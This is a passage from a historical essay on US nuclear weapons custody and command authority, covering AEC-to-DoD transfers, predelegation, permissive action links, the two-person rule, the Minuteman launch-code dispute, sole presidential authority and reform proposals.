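Wilson was right that an officer could obey the AEC's rules as faithfully as a civilian, but a separate custodian was valuable because he could refuse the commander. Once the commander was also the custodian, he could break the rules without anyone else's agreement. The AEC kept its legal title to custody, its rules and its reports, and the weapons presumably still counted as its own in the custody figures. From 1956 those figures therefore overstate what civilians physically held.

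### Transfer in an emergency

The AEC and DoD also had to plan for a war that began while capsules were still in civilian hands. Until 1956 the president had to approve each release. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays, and in a joint letter of 23 March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) and the AEC warned Eisenhower that these delays had occurred without the disruption of a real attack. They asked for automatic transfer, and he approved it on 4 April.

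The *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956) between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense set out the procedure. A "Defense Emergency" existed if a senior commander confirmed a major communist attack on American or allied forces overseas, or any open attack on the United States. It also existed if the head of continental air defence declared an alert or issued a yellow or red air-raid warning. Seven other commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command, held a secret code word and could declare an emergency themselves.

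The local commander then signed a certificate, quoted the code word and handed the certificate to the AEC custodian, who had to release every finished weapon immediately. During an air-defence alert, the commander did not need the code word. The president and the AEC's chairman received a report that the transfer had begun. The weapons were to go back to the AEC when the commanders or a higher authority judged that the emergency was over.

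The joint letter had assured Eisenhower that a transfer did not "in any way imply authority to use the weapons", which was legally correct. But the custodian could check only the certificate and, where one was required, the code word, and had no right to delay the transfer to ask whether an attack was really under way. The procedure therefore ended civilian custody at the moment of greatest tension, when a mistaken or unauthorised launch was most likely.

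A revised memorandum, effective 4 March 1960, ended automatic transfer. After a declaration of emergency, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority now had to order the transfer, so a single regional commander could no longer trigger it. The safeguard was sensible but late, because it covered only the weapons still in AEC custody, and by then DoD held all the dispersed ones.

### The 1959 order

In 1958 Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles pressed the AEC to give up custody of the dispersed high-yield weapons, and it agreed. Eisenhower approved the change on 3 January 1959. He ordered the transfer on 26 February, after the AEC had informed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC kept only a reserve that the Joint Chiefs had not assigned to any commander.

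According to the Department of Defense (DoD) history, this placed about 82 per cent of the stockpile under the DoD, but the custody figures for the end of June give 68 per cent. The higher number may include weapons that Eisenhower had authorised for transfer but the AEC had not yet delivered. The AEC's share shrank quickly. According to the AEC history that Belk forwarded, it was under 10 per cent once the agencies carried out the orders for fiscal years 1960 and 1961.

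Eisenhower nevertheless reviewed and signed every dispersal authorisation himself. His staff left the numbers out of the letters he signed and listed them on a separate key, which his aide General Andrew Goodpaster held. Although civilians no longer held the weapons, a civilian president therefore still decided how many the armed forces could have and roughly where.

### The last 1,800 weapons

In May 1961 the AEC apparently still wanted to keep the weapons in its custody. Belk inferred this from the AEC's history of custody, and thought the agency had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it". Five years later the AEC itself proposed to give up the weapons it still held.

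The dispersal plan for fiscal years 1965 and 1966 left it 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the stockpile, at eight storage sites that DoD ran. On 11 July 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, suggested transferring them all. That would abolish 36 posts and save $293,000 a year:

$293,000 ÷ 1,800 weapons ≈ $163 per weapon per year

Each post covered 50 weapons, and an average site had four or five AEC people. Even at 1966 prices, $163 a year per weapon was trivial, so cost alone cannot have justified the change. Seaborg's stronger argument was that AEC custody no longer served a practical purpose.

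The AEC's custody of its remaining 1,800 weapons was not a barrier to unauthorised use. Those weapons were 6 per cent of the stockpile, which implies a total of about 30,000, so DoD already held some 28,000, including all those that were ready to fire. A rogue officer would have had no reason to start with the AEC's reserve. AEC custody still meant that civilians counted the 1,800 weapons independently, and that no regional commander could obtain them without an order from the Joint Chiefs or above. These benefits were small, but the arrangement imposed very little burden.

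A dispute over the wording of the presidential order prolonged the negotiations. The AEC wanted the order to list its continuing responsibilities for the stockpile, while DoD feared that a list would put the AEC's interpretation beyond challenge. They compromised on an order that referred to the responsibilities without listing them. President Johnson gave the order on 10 February 1967, and the two agencies signed a new stockpile agreement in March. The AEC kept its role in quality checks, major modifications and the retirement of old weapons. According to a later memorandum published by the State Department, the AEC from then on handed finished warheads over to DoD as it produced and certified them.

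### Why custody moved

Wellerstein offers three connected explanations: a more dangerous strategic situation, an AEC that fought less hard, and changes in weapon design.

The Soviet threat explains much of what happened between 1953 and 1959. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, and American planners increasingly feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to collect capsules. The Department of Defense history also says that the time to decide had fallen from hours to minutes, and that AEC custody of warheads on missiles in silos and submarines would have weakened deterrence. But it gives this as a reason for the 1967 transfer, and DoD had held such weapons since 1959. Short warning can't explain the transfer of a reserve in storage, or why the Joint Chiefs declined extra capsules in the middle of the Korean War.

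An explanation based on the AEC's declining resistance fits more of the record. Its staff proposed the first transfer in 1950, its commissioners declined to support Strauss in 1954, and its chairman initiated the last transfer in 1966. According to the AEC's own history, any concerted effort to defend civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. The agency always kept some power, and it won the 600-kiloton rule when Eisenhower was willing to support it. But it had relied on soldiers to look after the stockpile since the 1940s, which made its claim to custody hard to defend once a president stopped insisting on it.

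The size of the stockpile added to the pressure, though perhaps less than it seems. At the 1966 ratio of one post for every 50 weapons, civilian custody of all 30,000 would have needed about 600 people and cost about $4.9 million a year. Dispersal to hundreds of sites would have multiplied the cost, since even a base with a handful of bombs needs someone on duty at all hours. The United States could still have afforded it, but custodians also slowed the forces down, which was the harder problem.

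The dates do not support treating sealed-pit designs as the decisive cause of the early transfers, as is often done because these designs stopped civilians from locking the core away separately. DoD had a third of the stockpile by June 1955, when the core was still normally kept in a separate capsule, and the high-yield bombs over which the AEC and DoD argued in 1956 had capsules too. Sealed pits mattered more afterwards, because they made it difficult to return to the old division of custody.

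Wellerstein also questions whether technology was an independent cause. He argues that designers could have produced weapons suited to civilian custody if that had been the government's main concern, and that they moved away from divisible weapons partly because custody was already changing. The National Guard's Nike Hercules sites support his point, because federal detachments there controlled the weapons' arming plugs. AEC custodians could in principle have done the same at an Air Force base. This would have caused some delay and made the weapons less convenient, and by the mid-1950s neither Eisenhower nor the AEC was prepared to accept that.

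In *Guarding the guardians*, Feaver presents a model of how nuclear command evolves. His history of custody describes a breach in assertive control from 1950 to 1952, a shift to delegative control from 1953 to 1958, and a "resurgence of assertive control" from 1959 to 1962. The resurgence began the year DoD took custody of the high-yield weapons, which makes sense only if civilians can tighten control without holding the weapons. The always/never problem suggests why they would want tighter control. Fear of a surprise attack leads a government to spread its weapons among the forces that will use them, and once thousands of weapons are at distant bases, accidents and unauthorised use become the greater worry.

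Kennedy wanted to get "the nuclear genie back in the bottle", at least in Europe. In his first decisions on dispersing nuclear weapons, he held the programme for fiscal year 1962 at the level Eisenhower had approved for 1961, but he did not send the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians back to the bases.

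## Locks, codes and the two-person rule

When Kennedy took office, the American nuclear weapons that U.S. troops guarded least closely were in Europe, on allies' aircraft and missiles. Taking them back would have broken promises to NATO, so his administration looked for a way to leave them in place but make them unusable by anyone without permission to fire them.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

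In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to set up stocks of American warheads in Europe. Under a plan from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American personnel would keep custody, as US law required, while each host country provided storage sites and guarded them against attack. The standard for custody, according to the Department of Defense history, was that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force".

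A locked bunker with an American at the door met that standard, but it was less clear that an armed aircraft on a runway did. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert. Selected squadrons kept two aircraft ready to take off within fifteen minutes, with complete American bombs on board. The Jupiter missiles that the United States supplied to Italy and Turkey had their warheads attached, and launching one required both an American officer's key and action by the host country's crew.

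Congress had not expected this. When it amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to allow more cooperation with allies, defence officials assured it that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. Ramey, a member of the Joint Committee's staff, argued in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the "2 key" system gave the United States joint custody at most. He also thought the government should have told Congress before changing the arrangement, even if it had good technical reasons.

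In February 1960, the committee held a hearing on a plan to arm allied interceptors with Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket. Representative Chet Holifield, the acting chairman, accepted that an American watching a parked aircraft was almost as good as a soldier guarding a bunker. But he said that once "the wheels are up", the United States had lost possession, and the president had no constitutional authority to allow that before hostilities began. The committee took "hostilities" to mean that an enemy had actually fired on allied forces or territory.

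Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, was stricter. He believed that attaching an American weapon to any allied aircraft or missile created joint custody, even on the ground. He proposed a law that would permit joint possession but give Congress a vote on each arrangement. It would also let DoD transfer weapons to allies after war broke out or the president declared a national emergency.

DoD and the State Department maintained that the United States still had full custody. They argued that the degree of possession had to depend on the weapon and the time available. With slower weapons, the American custodian kept a part the weapon needed to detonate. With a Jupiter, removing such a part would have taken too long, so custody rested on the agreement with the host government and the American officer's control of the launch. The State Department added that the president could let armed allied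 aircraft take off when an attack was imminent.

Anderson had the better legal argument, because the 1958 assurances described separate components but the alert aircraft carried complete bombs. The executive branch also used each reduction in reaction time to justify a looser definition of custody. The Genie plan lapsed in the summer of 1960 for lack of money, but the bombers stayed on alert.

### The inspection of late 1960

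In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members of the committee visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see the arrangements for themselves. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent Kennedy their findings in a letter of 15 February 1961, warning of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" system of custody.

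The inspectors found that the Department of Defense had ignored the intent of the law and failed to keep Congress informed. The government had also made secret agreements with allies outside Congress's review procedure. At one base, the link to Norstad's headquarters in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

They wanted the government either to stop the alert procedures or to ask Congress openly to change the law. They said custody rules belonged in agreements between governments, which Congress could review, and not in arrangements between military services. They also called for better communications, protection of the weapons against rifle fire, and a coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), on every weapon in NATO Europe.

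A survey party from DoD and the AEC, with observers from the State Department and the committee's staff, toured ten sites in April 1962. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), one State Department observer's account, reported that at the Air Force sites with armed aircraft or missiles, the Americans carried pistols only for self-protection and did not control who came in. It said allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons and called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". The committee later heard that a recent inspection, apparently the same one, had found great improvement in security. Both accounts can be true. Better fences and more guards protected the weapons from intruders, but most of the guards were allied soldiers, whom American custody was meant to restrain.

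### What a coded lock does

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. In a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) recalled that the device was meant to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt". The AEC's laboratories began developing it soon after the inspectors came home.

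A permissive action link (PAL) blocks a step the weapon must complete before it can arm. Depending on the design, it interrupts an electrical path or covers the place where someone must insert a part. Soldiers can guard, move and load a locked weapon, but they cannot make it produce a nuclear explosion without the code. The lock therefore serves part of the purpose of the old removable capsule, but headquarters withholds a code instead of a physical part and can send it by radio in seconds. However, someone can copy a code without anyone noticing.

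Short codes are easy to guess if the lock allows unlimited attempts. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and a person who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock disabled the weapon after, say, ten wrong entries, the chance of guessing correctly would be one in a thousand. Later PALs included such a limit and accepted longer codes.

Someone with enough time and skill might bypass a lock instead of guessing its code. Designers recognised early that the first models, which they had added to existing circuits, were vulnerable to this. They later buried the lock deep inside the weapon and added features that would ruin the weapon if anyone tampered with it. Even a perfect lock can't stop a thief from taking the fissile material or prevent an accidental explosion of the conventional charge.

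Someone must still decide who should have the code to a permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving the custodian the code would restore the readiness and the risk that existed before the lock. A PAL gives civilians control only if they also decide who gets the codes and when, and only until the codes are released. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises use, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

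### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy inherited a dispersal order that Eisenhower had signed four days before leaving office. The AEC's acting chairman, who had accompanied the inspectors in Europe, told Kennedy on 7 February 1961 that the agency would delay carrying out the order to give him time to review it. The Joint Chiefs protested. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified records, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for PALs were under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* lists a presidential memorandum of 6 April 1961 on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use.

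The pause ended before the locks arrived. In the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) on 1 May, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said that about 500 warheads had been in Europe for allied forces and that the president had approved 1,000 more. PALs would have top priority, but the administration would not delay the warheads until the locks were ready. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation, not dispersal. Gilpatric replied that the United States had already supplied the aircraft and missiles, so withholding the warheads would be bad faith. The promise of locks thus made it easier for the administration to triple the number of weapons whose custody worried Congress.

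Wiesner sent Kennedy five options on 29 May. Each added weapons to the one before.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | Those British systems too | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
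| 4 | Weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Those US systems too, and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option on 6 June, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160. He also told the AEC to start urgent research on more capable devices. More than half of the money, $13.2 million, was for weapons assigned to American forces, so the programme was never limited to weapons assigned to allies.

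Wiesner had listed four things a lock might achieve:

1. It could stop a mentally disturbed individual.
2. It could meet the legal and political need for American control.
3. It could prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. It could make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available equipment would probably stop an individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect against seizure, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question aside. For some bombs and short-range missiles he could offer only a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, and he had nothing for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon meant for use near the front.

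The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority that March, but the locks spread slowly. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had none. As late as 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a temporary measure. Newer electronic locks let a headquarters unlock one group of weapons without unlocking the rest, and let crews practise with training codes that did not arm the weapons.

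### Two people, and which two

The armed forces use the two-person rule to guard against people whom locks cannot stop, such as a technician who damages a weapon during maintenance or a custodian who already has the code. Under the rule, no one is ever alone with a weapon or able to complete a critical step alone. Both people must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong move by the other.

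A simple calculation shows the appeal of the rule. Suppose one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon if given the chance. If the armed forces paired people at random and each acted independently, both members of a pair would be dangerous in only one case in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The two-person rule is less safe in practice than it would be if the two people acted independently. They serve in the same unit, hear the same rumours and obey the same commander, so anything that persuades one may well persuade the other, and one may be able to threaten the other. The rule works best against a lone individual. A code kept somewhere else is better protection against a mutinous unit or a convincing false order.

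In Europe, according to *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, allied personnel worked so closely with the armed aircraft and missiles that they helped enforce the two-person rule on the Americans. An ally was at least a more independent witness than a comrade from the same unit. But the Americans were there to check the allies, and a few custodians could hardly do that while relying on the allies' help.

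Screening aims to lower the share of people who would misuse a weapon, which is the first number in the calculation. The 1960 inspectors had criticised how the services chose and trained the American custodians. By September 1962 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had heard that the services were paying more attention to selection and training, including emotional stability and background checks. Every American custodian in the 1962 survey needed at least a "secret" clearance, and the Air Force required "top secret". It could grant that clearance after either a background investigation or fifteen years' satisfactory service, up from ten. Long service is reasonable evidence of loyalty but weak evidence of a person's current state of mind. The services later adopted continuing assessment through what became the Personnel Reliability Program, which lets commanders remove someone from nuclear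 duty when illness, drinking, debt or behaviour raises concern.

### Readiness and the Minuteman codes

Lemnitzer told the committee that PALs were useful in some places but could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, troops in the field would have weapons they could not fire. Wiesner answered that any system of control already depended on getting an order through, and that a code could travel with the order. This works only while communications survive. In a war where they might fail, commanders would need the codes in advance, as they would under predelegation.

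The pressure for speed was greatest in the intercontinental missile force. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Air Force's silo-based Minuteman missile, recalled in an oral history for the National Park Service that a crew could fire within sixty seconds of receiving a launch order. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover these missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on them until officials had considered a feasibility report.

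In 2004 Blair wrote that the Air Force had met the demand for an unlocking code on Minuteman missiles by setting the code to eight zeros, violating the spirit of Kennedy's directive. The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked for an explanation. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

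Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own documents. A manual in force in 1973 listed eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. From then on, crews needed a code they would receive only with a valid launch order.

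Blair's documents are stronger evidence than the bare denial. The denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not regard the zeros as the code, since the 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that became available to the launch equipment when a crew member turned a switch. But the missiles would have been no safer, because the crew already had everything it needed to unlock them, whatever the digits were. According to the command's own history, the 1977 change was meant to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability".

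That change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one member sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule, and the command needed a technical substitute. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

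In *The secret code is 00000000*, a reply to Blair's original essay, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair confused two devices. A PAL is part of the warhead and protects it even if someone removes it from the missile, while the Minuteman control regulated the launch. Bellovin also argues that PALs were a response to the danger of capture and allied custody and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". He is right about the devices, and the scope of Kennedy's order supports his account of the PAL's original purpose. But by 1963 officials were considering a permissive link for Minuteman, so they had at least recognised that American launch crews might need one too.

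### Missiles at sea

The committee that had recommended locks for NATO Europe did not want them on American ships. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone further than the committee expected, and that locks could cause delay where weapons were "completely in our own hands". The argument against locks was stronger for submarines, because no foreign troops were aboard, an enemy was unlikely to capture the boat, and a message might not reach it under water. A submarine force is also supposed to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government's communications, when a code would be hardest to deliver.

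For decades the Navy therefore relied on people. Launching a missile required several officers with separate keys and the cooperation of much of the crew, so a captain could not do it alone. This was a demanding version of the two-person rule, with the same weakness, because a crew that believed its captain had a valid order would help carry it out. The crew had everything it needed for a launch on board. The Navy did not add a coded control to its ballistic missile submarines until the 1990s, and like the Minuteman system, it restricts the launch rather than locking the warhead from inside. Britain still sends its missile submarines to sea without a coded control.

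## Who may order use

Command over use is the power to permit the use of a weapon. It is separate from possession because a president can grant or withdraw it without moving a weapon. For decades, the crew of an American missile submarine had everything it needed for a launch except permission. The Army lost command over use in August 1945, while it still held every atomic bomb, and the armed forces took over most of the stockpile in the 1950s without formally regaining that power.

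### From noninterference to sole authority

Truman knew of the plan to bomb Hiroshima and could have stopped it, but he did not issue the order. General Groves drafted the order, and the Army sent it on 25 July 1945 on the authority of the secretary of war and the chief of staff. It allowed General Carl Spaatz to bomb any of four cities, then to drop more bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, quotes Groves's later description of Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

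On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, replied by hand that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which gave Truman a diplomatic reason to stop. But Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

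Marshall's note covered only the war with Japan. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, pointed out that nobody had settled who would order an atomic attack in the next war. According to an excerpt from Wellerstein's book published on CrimeReads, Royall suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might give the order themselves. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, rejected that idea in September. It required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly but left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

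This left the armed forces planning around a weapon they might never be allowed to use. Wainstein and colleagues note that, despite the talk of deterrence, nobody could be sure the president would authorise its use. It also left the president almost unconstrained. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, cited by Knight-Boyle, judged that the council's policies before 1974 placed virtually no limits on nuclear use.

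Truman said publicly that "by law" only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 only partly supports that claim, because it let him decide whether the armed forces received weapons but did not require his approval for each use afterwards. Today the president's authority to order use is usually based on his constitutional role as commander in chief. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "history had given him this power".

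Truman also guarded his authority against allies. In December 1950 Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, asked for a written promise of consultation, and Truman agreed only to say that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later presidents promised Britain and NATO more, but with qualifications such as "if time permits".

### Eisenhower's advance permission

Truman had kept the decision for himself to prevent unnecessary use. As Soviet forces grew, Eisenhower had to consider the opposite danger, that nobody could reach the president in time. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked members whether a commander whose radar showed bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon at hand.

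In April Eisenhower gave air-defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. About two weeks earlier he had approved the automatic release of Atomic Energy Commission weapons in an emergency. On paper, an air-defence commander could now obtain warheads and fire them without speaking to the president.

The authorisation of May 1957, and the detailed instructions Eisenhower approved in 1959, extended predelegation beyond air defence. Certain senior commanders could order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven three- or four-star commanders held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

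The alternatives to predelegation also had serious faults. The constitutional line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and a nuclear attack on Washington could kill most of them. Few of the survivors would know the war plans. Command could instead pass automatically from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the officers, but if communications failed, several people might each believe they were in charge. Predelegation at least let the president set conditions beforehand.

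Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret, although presidential delegations of authority should appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Feaver and Geers point out that revealing a little about predelegation could strengthen deterrence, but revealing too much would help an enemy defeat it. Allies were a further difficulty because air-defence warheads would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Eisenhower spoke of the "weakness of coalitions" when discussing these warheads in June 1958.

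Secrecy made it harder to notice when a commander understood the terms differently from the president. General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike, and Eisenhower's instructions covered only the response to an attack. Eisenhower evidently saw the risk of such misreadings, because he asked his secretary of defense to make sure the commanders were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions.

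The formal rule held, since every commander would have acted on a president's authority. But the president would have made the decision years earlier, without being able to know the details of the attack. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

By 1968 the standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, no matter which country had attacked. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changes, and he agreed that commanders should answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. The advisers also wanted the option of a nuclear response against only one of the two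 countries.

Later presidents withdrew more of this authority as warning and communications improved. Knight-Boyle concludes that predelegation has ended altogether, and that the last formal grant, for air defence, lapsed in 1992. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public did not know whether any remained. Knight-Boyle's conclusion fits the available evidence, including a former nuclear commander's view that the risks came to outweigh the benefits, but the relevant orders are still classified.

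### How an order travels today

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some analysts count about 250 systems in the network that supports the president's authority. Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describe how an order would pass through this network.

| Stage | What happens | Who could refuse or object |
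|---|---|---|
| Decision | The president chooses a prepared option from the "black book", asks for a new one, or waits | Only the president decides |
| Consultation | The Pentagon's command centre connects the president with advisers | Advisers can object, but they have no veto, and the president can ignore them |
| Authentication | The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit" | Senior officers can question the order and must refuse it if it is unlawful |
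| Transmission | The command centre sends a coded message of about 150 characters | The same officers, for perhaps a minute |
| Execution | Crews check the message against sealed codes, unlock the weapons and turn their keys | Crews can refuse, but they do not know why the president gave the order |

The code on the card proves only that the caller is the president, not that the order is wise or lawful.

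If missiles were already on their way, every stage would be hurried. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast about half that. Once officers had assessed the warning, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews received the order, submarines could launch theirs in about 15 minutes, and nobody could recall any of them after launch.

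A launch crew that refused an order to fire would probably not prevent the launch. A squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers, and each crew that turns its keys casts one vote. Two votes launch the missiles, so at least four of the five crews would have to refuse to prevent a launch. The two-vote rule presumably ensures that the force can still fire after an enemy has destroyed some of the launch centres.

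American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. A nuclear strike, like any other, must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. Launch crews in underground bunkers cannot apply these tests, and they presume that an order reaching them through the chain of command is legal. The officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know whether an attack was under way, so meaningful refusal depends on them.

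General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without any crisis, he would want to know why they were having the conversation. He thought officers should begin by asking for more information rather than by refusing. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a revised order more often than to outright refusal.

This safeguard is much weaker in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He considered it proportionate, provided the president could show it would have that effect. Lawyers also review the options in the black book in advance, which gives an officer less reason to question one of them. Weaver was not very worried that a president might suddenly start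 a nuclear war in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who behaved erratically during a war.

### One civilian without a check

This is arguably the fullest form of civilian control, because one elected civilian decides, and no officer may start a nuclear war or overrule the president's refusal to start one. Past presidents' behaviour offers some support for this view. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president handled the responsibility, finds that most were horrified by the war plans they inherited and sought to avoid nuclear use.

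Giving the president sole authority is meant to keep the decision out of officers' hands, but a rule requiring two civilians to agree would do that just as completely, without concentrating the power in one person. Under sole authority, no other civilian can lawfully stop the president, so the system still relies on officers, who might prevent the worst decision by judging the order illegal.

In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Both men were civilians, but neither had the legal power to approve or block a president's order. Officers who followed Schlesinger's instruction would have disobeyed the elected commander in chief at the direction of one of his appointees.

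General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a similar step at the end of Donald Trump's first term. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. After the assault on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, he was especially concerned about Trump's behaviour and advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that his role in a launch conference was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

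On that account, Milley was asking officers to follow the normal procedure. If he had used the call to block a lawful order, a general would have taken over a civilian's decision. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman argue that a safeguard that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. Their objection also applies to Schlesinger's instruction. Milley and Schlesinger may have had good motives, but a later official could use the same methods for worse ones.

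### Proposals for a second approver

Betts and Waxman would require the secretary of defense to certify that an order really came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply during an enemy attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the secretary of defense certify to Congress that any order for a nuclear first strike was valid and lawful. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike.

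Critics reply that a second approver could delay the response to an imminent attack, and might be dead, out of reach or opposed. They also worry, according to a briefing paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that added complexity and uncertainty would weaken both deterrence and allies' confidence in American protection. These are strong objections to requiring a second approver for retaliation, when the president may have less than ten minutes. They are much weaker against the three proposals above, which do not change the rules for retaliation, because a president considering a first strike can usually choose when to act.

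The boundary between the two cases is harder to defend. If an enemy appeared to be preparing a launch, officials might disagree about whether the country was already under attack, which could confuse the chain of command. Some allies also rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher mentions this reliance as an obstacle to restricting the purpose of the arsenal, but she still considers checks on a first strike a promising area for reform.

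Other objections concern who the second person would be. A secretary of defense owes the job to the president and so may not be independent, and a veto by an unelected official may be unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes Congress's power to limit the president's authority over nuclear use as unresolved. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist.

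That conclusion is too pessimistic about first strikes. Even a compliant attorney general would have to put their own name to the decision, and the officer at the command centre would have a lawful reason to wait if the certificate were missing. At present that officer has to judge the order's legality alone and may face prosecution for getting it wrong.

### The rule that a human must decide

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China issued a non-binding statement affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that artificial intelligence should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons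 Use at a Glance* (2026), the Trump administration went further in May 2026 and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions as well as carrying them out.

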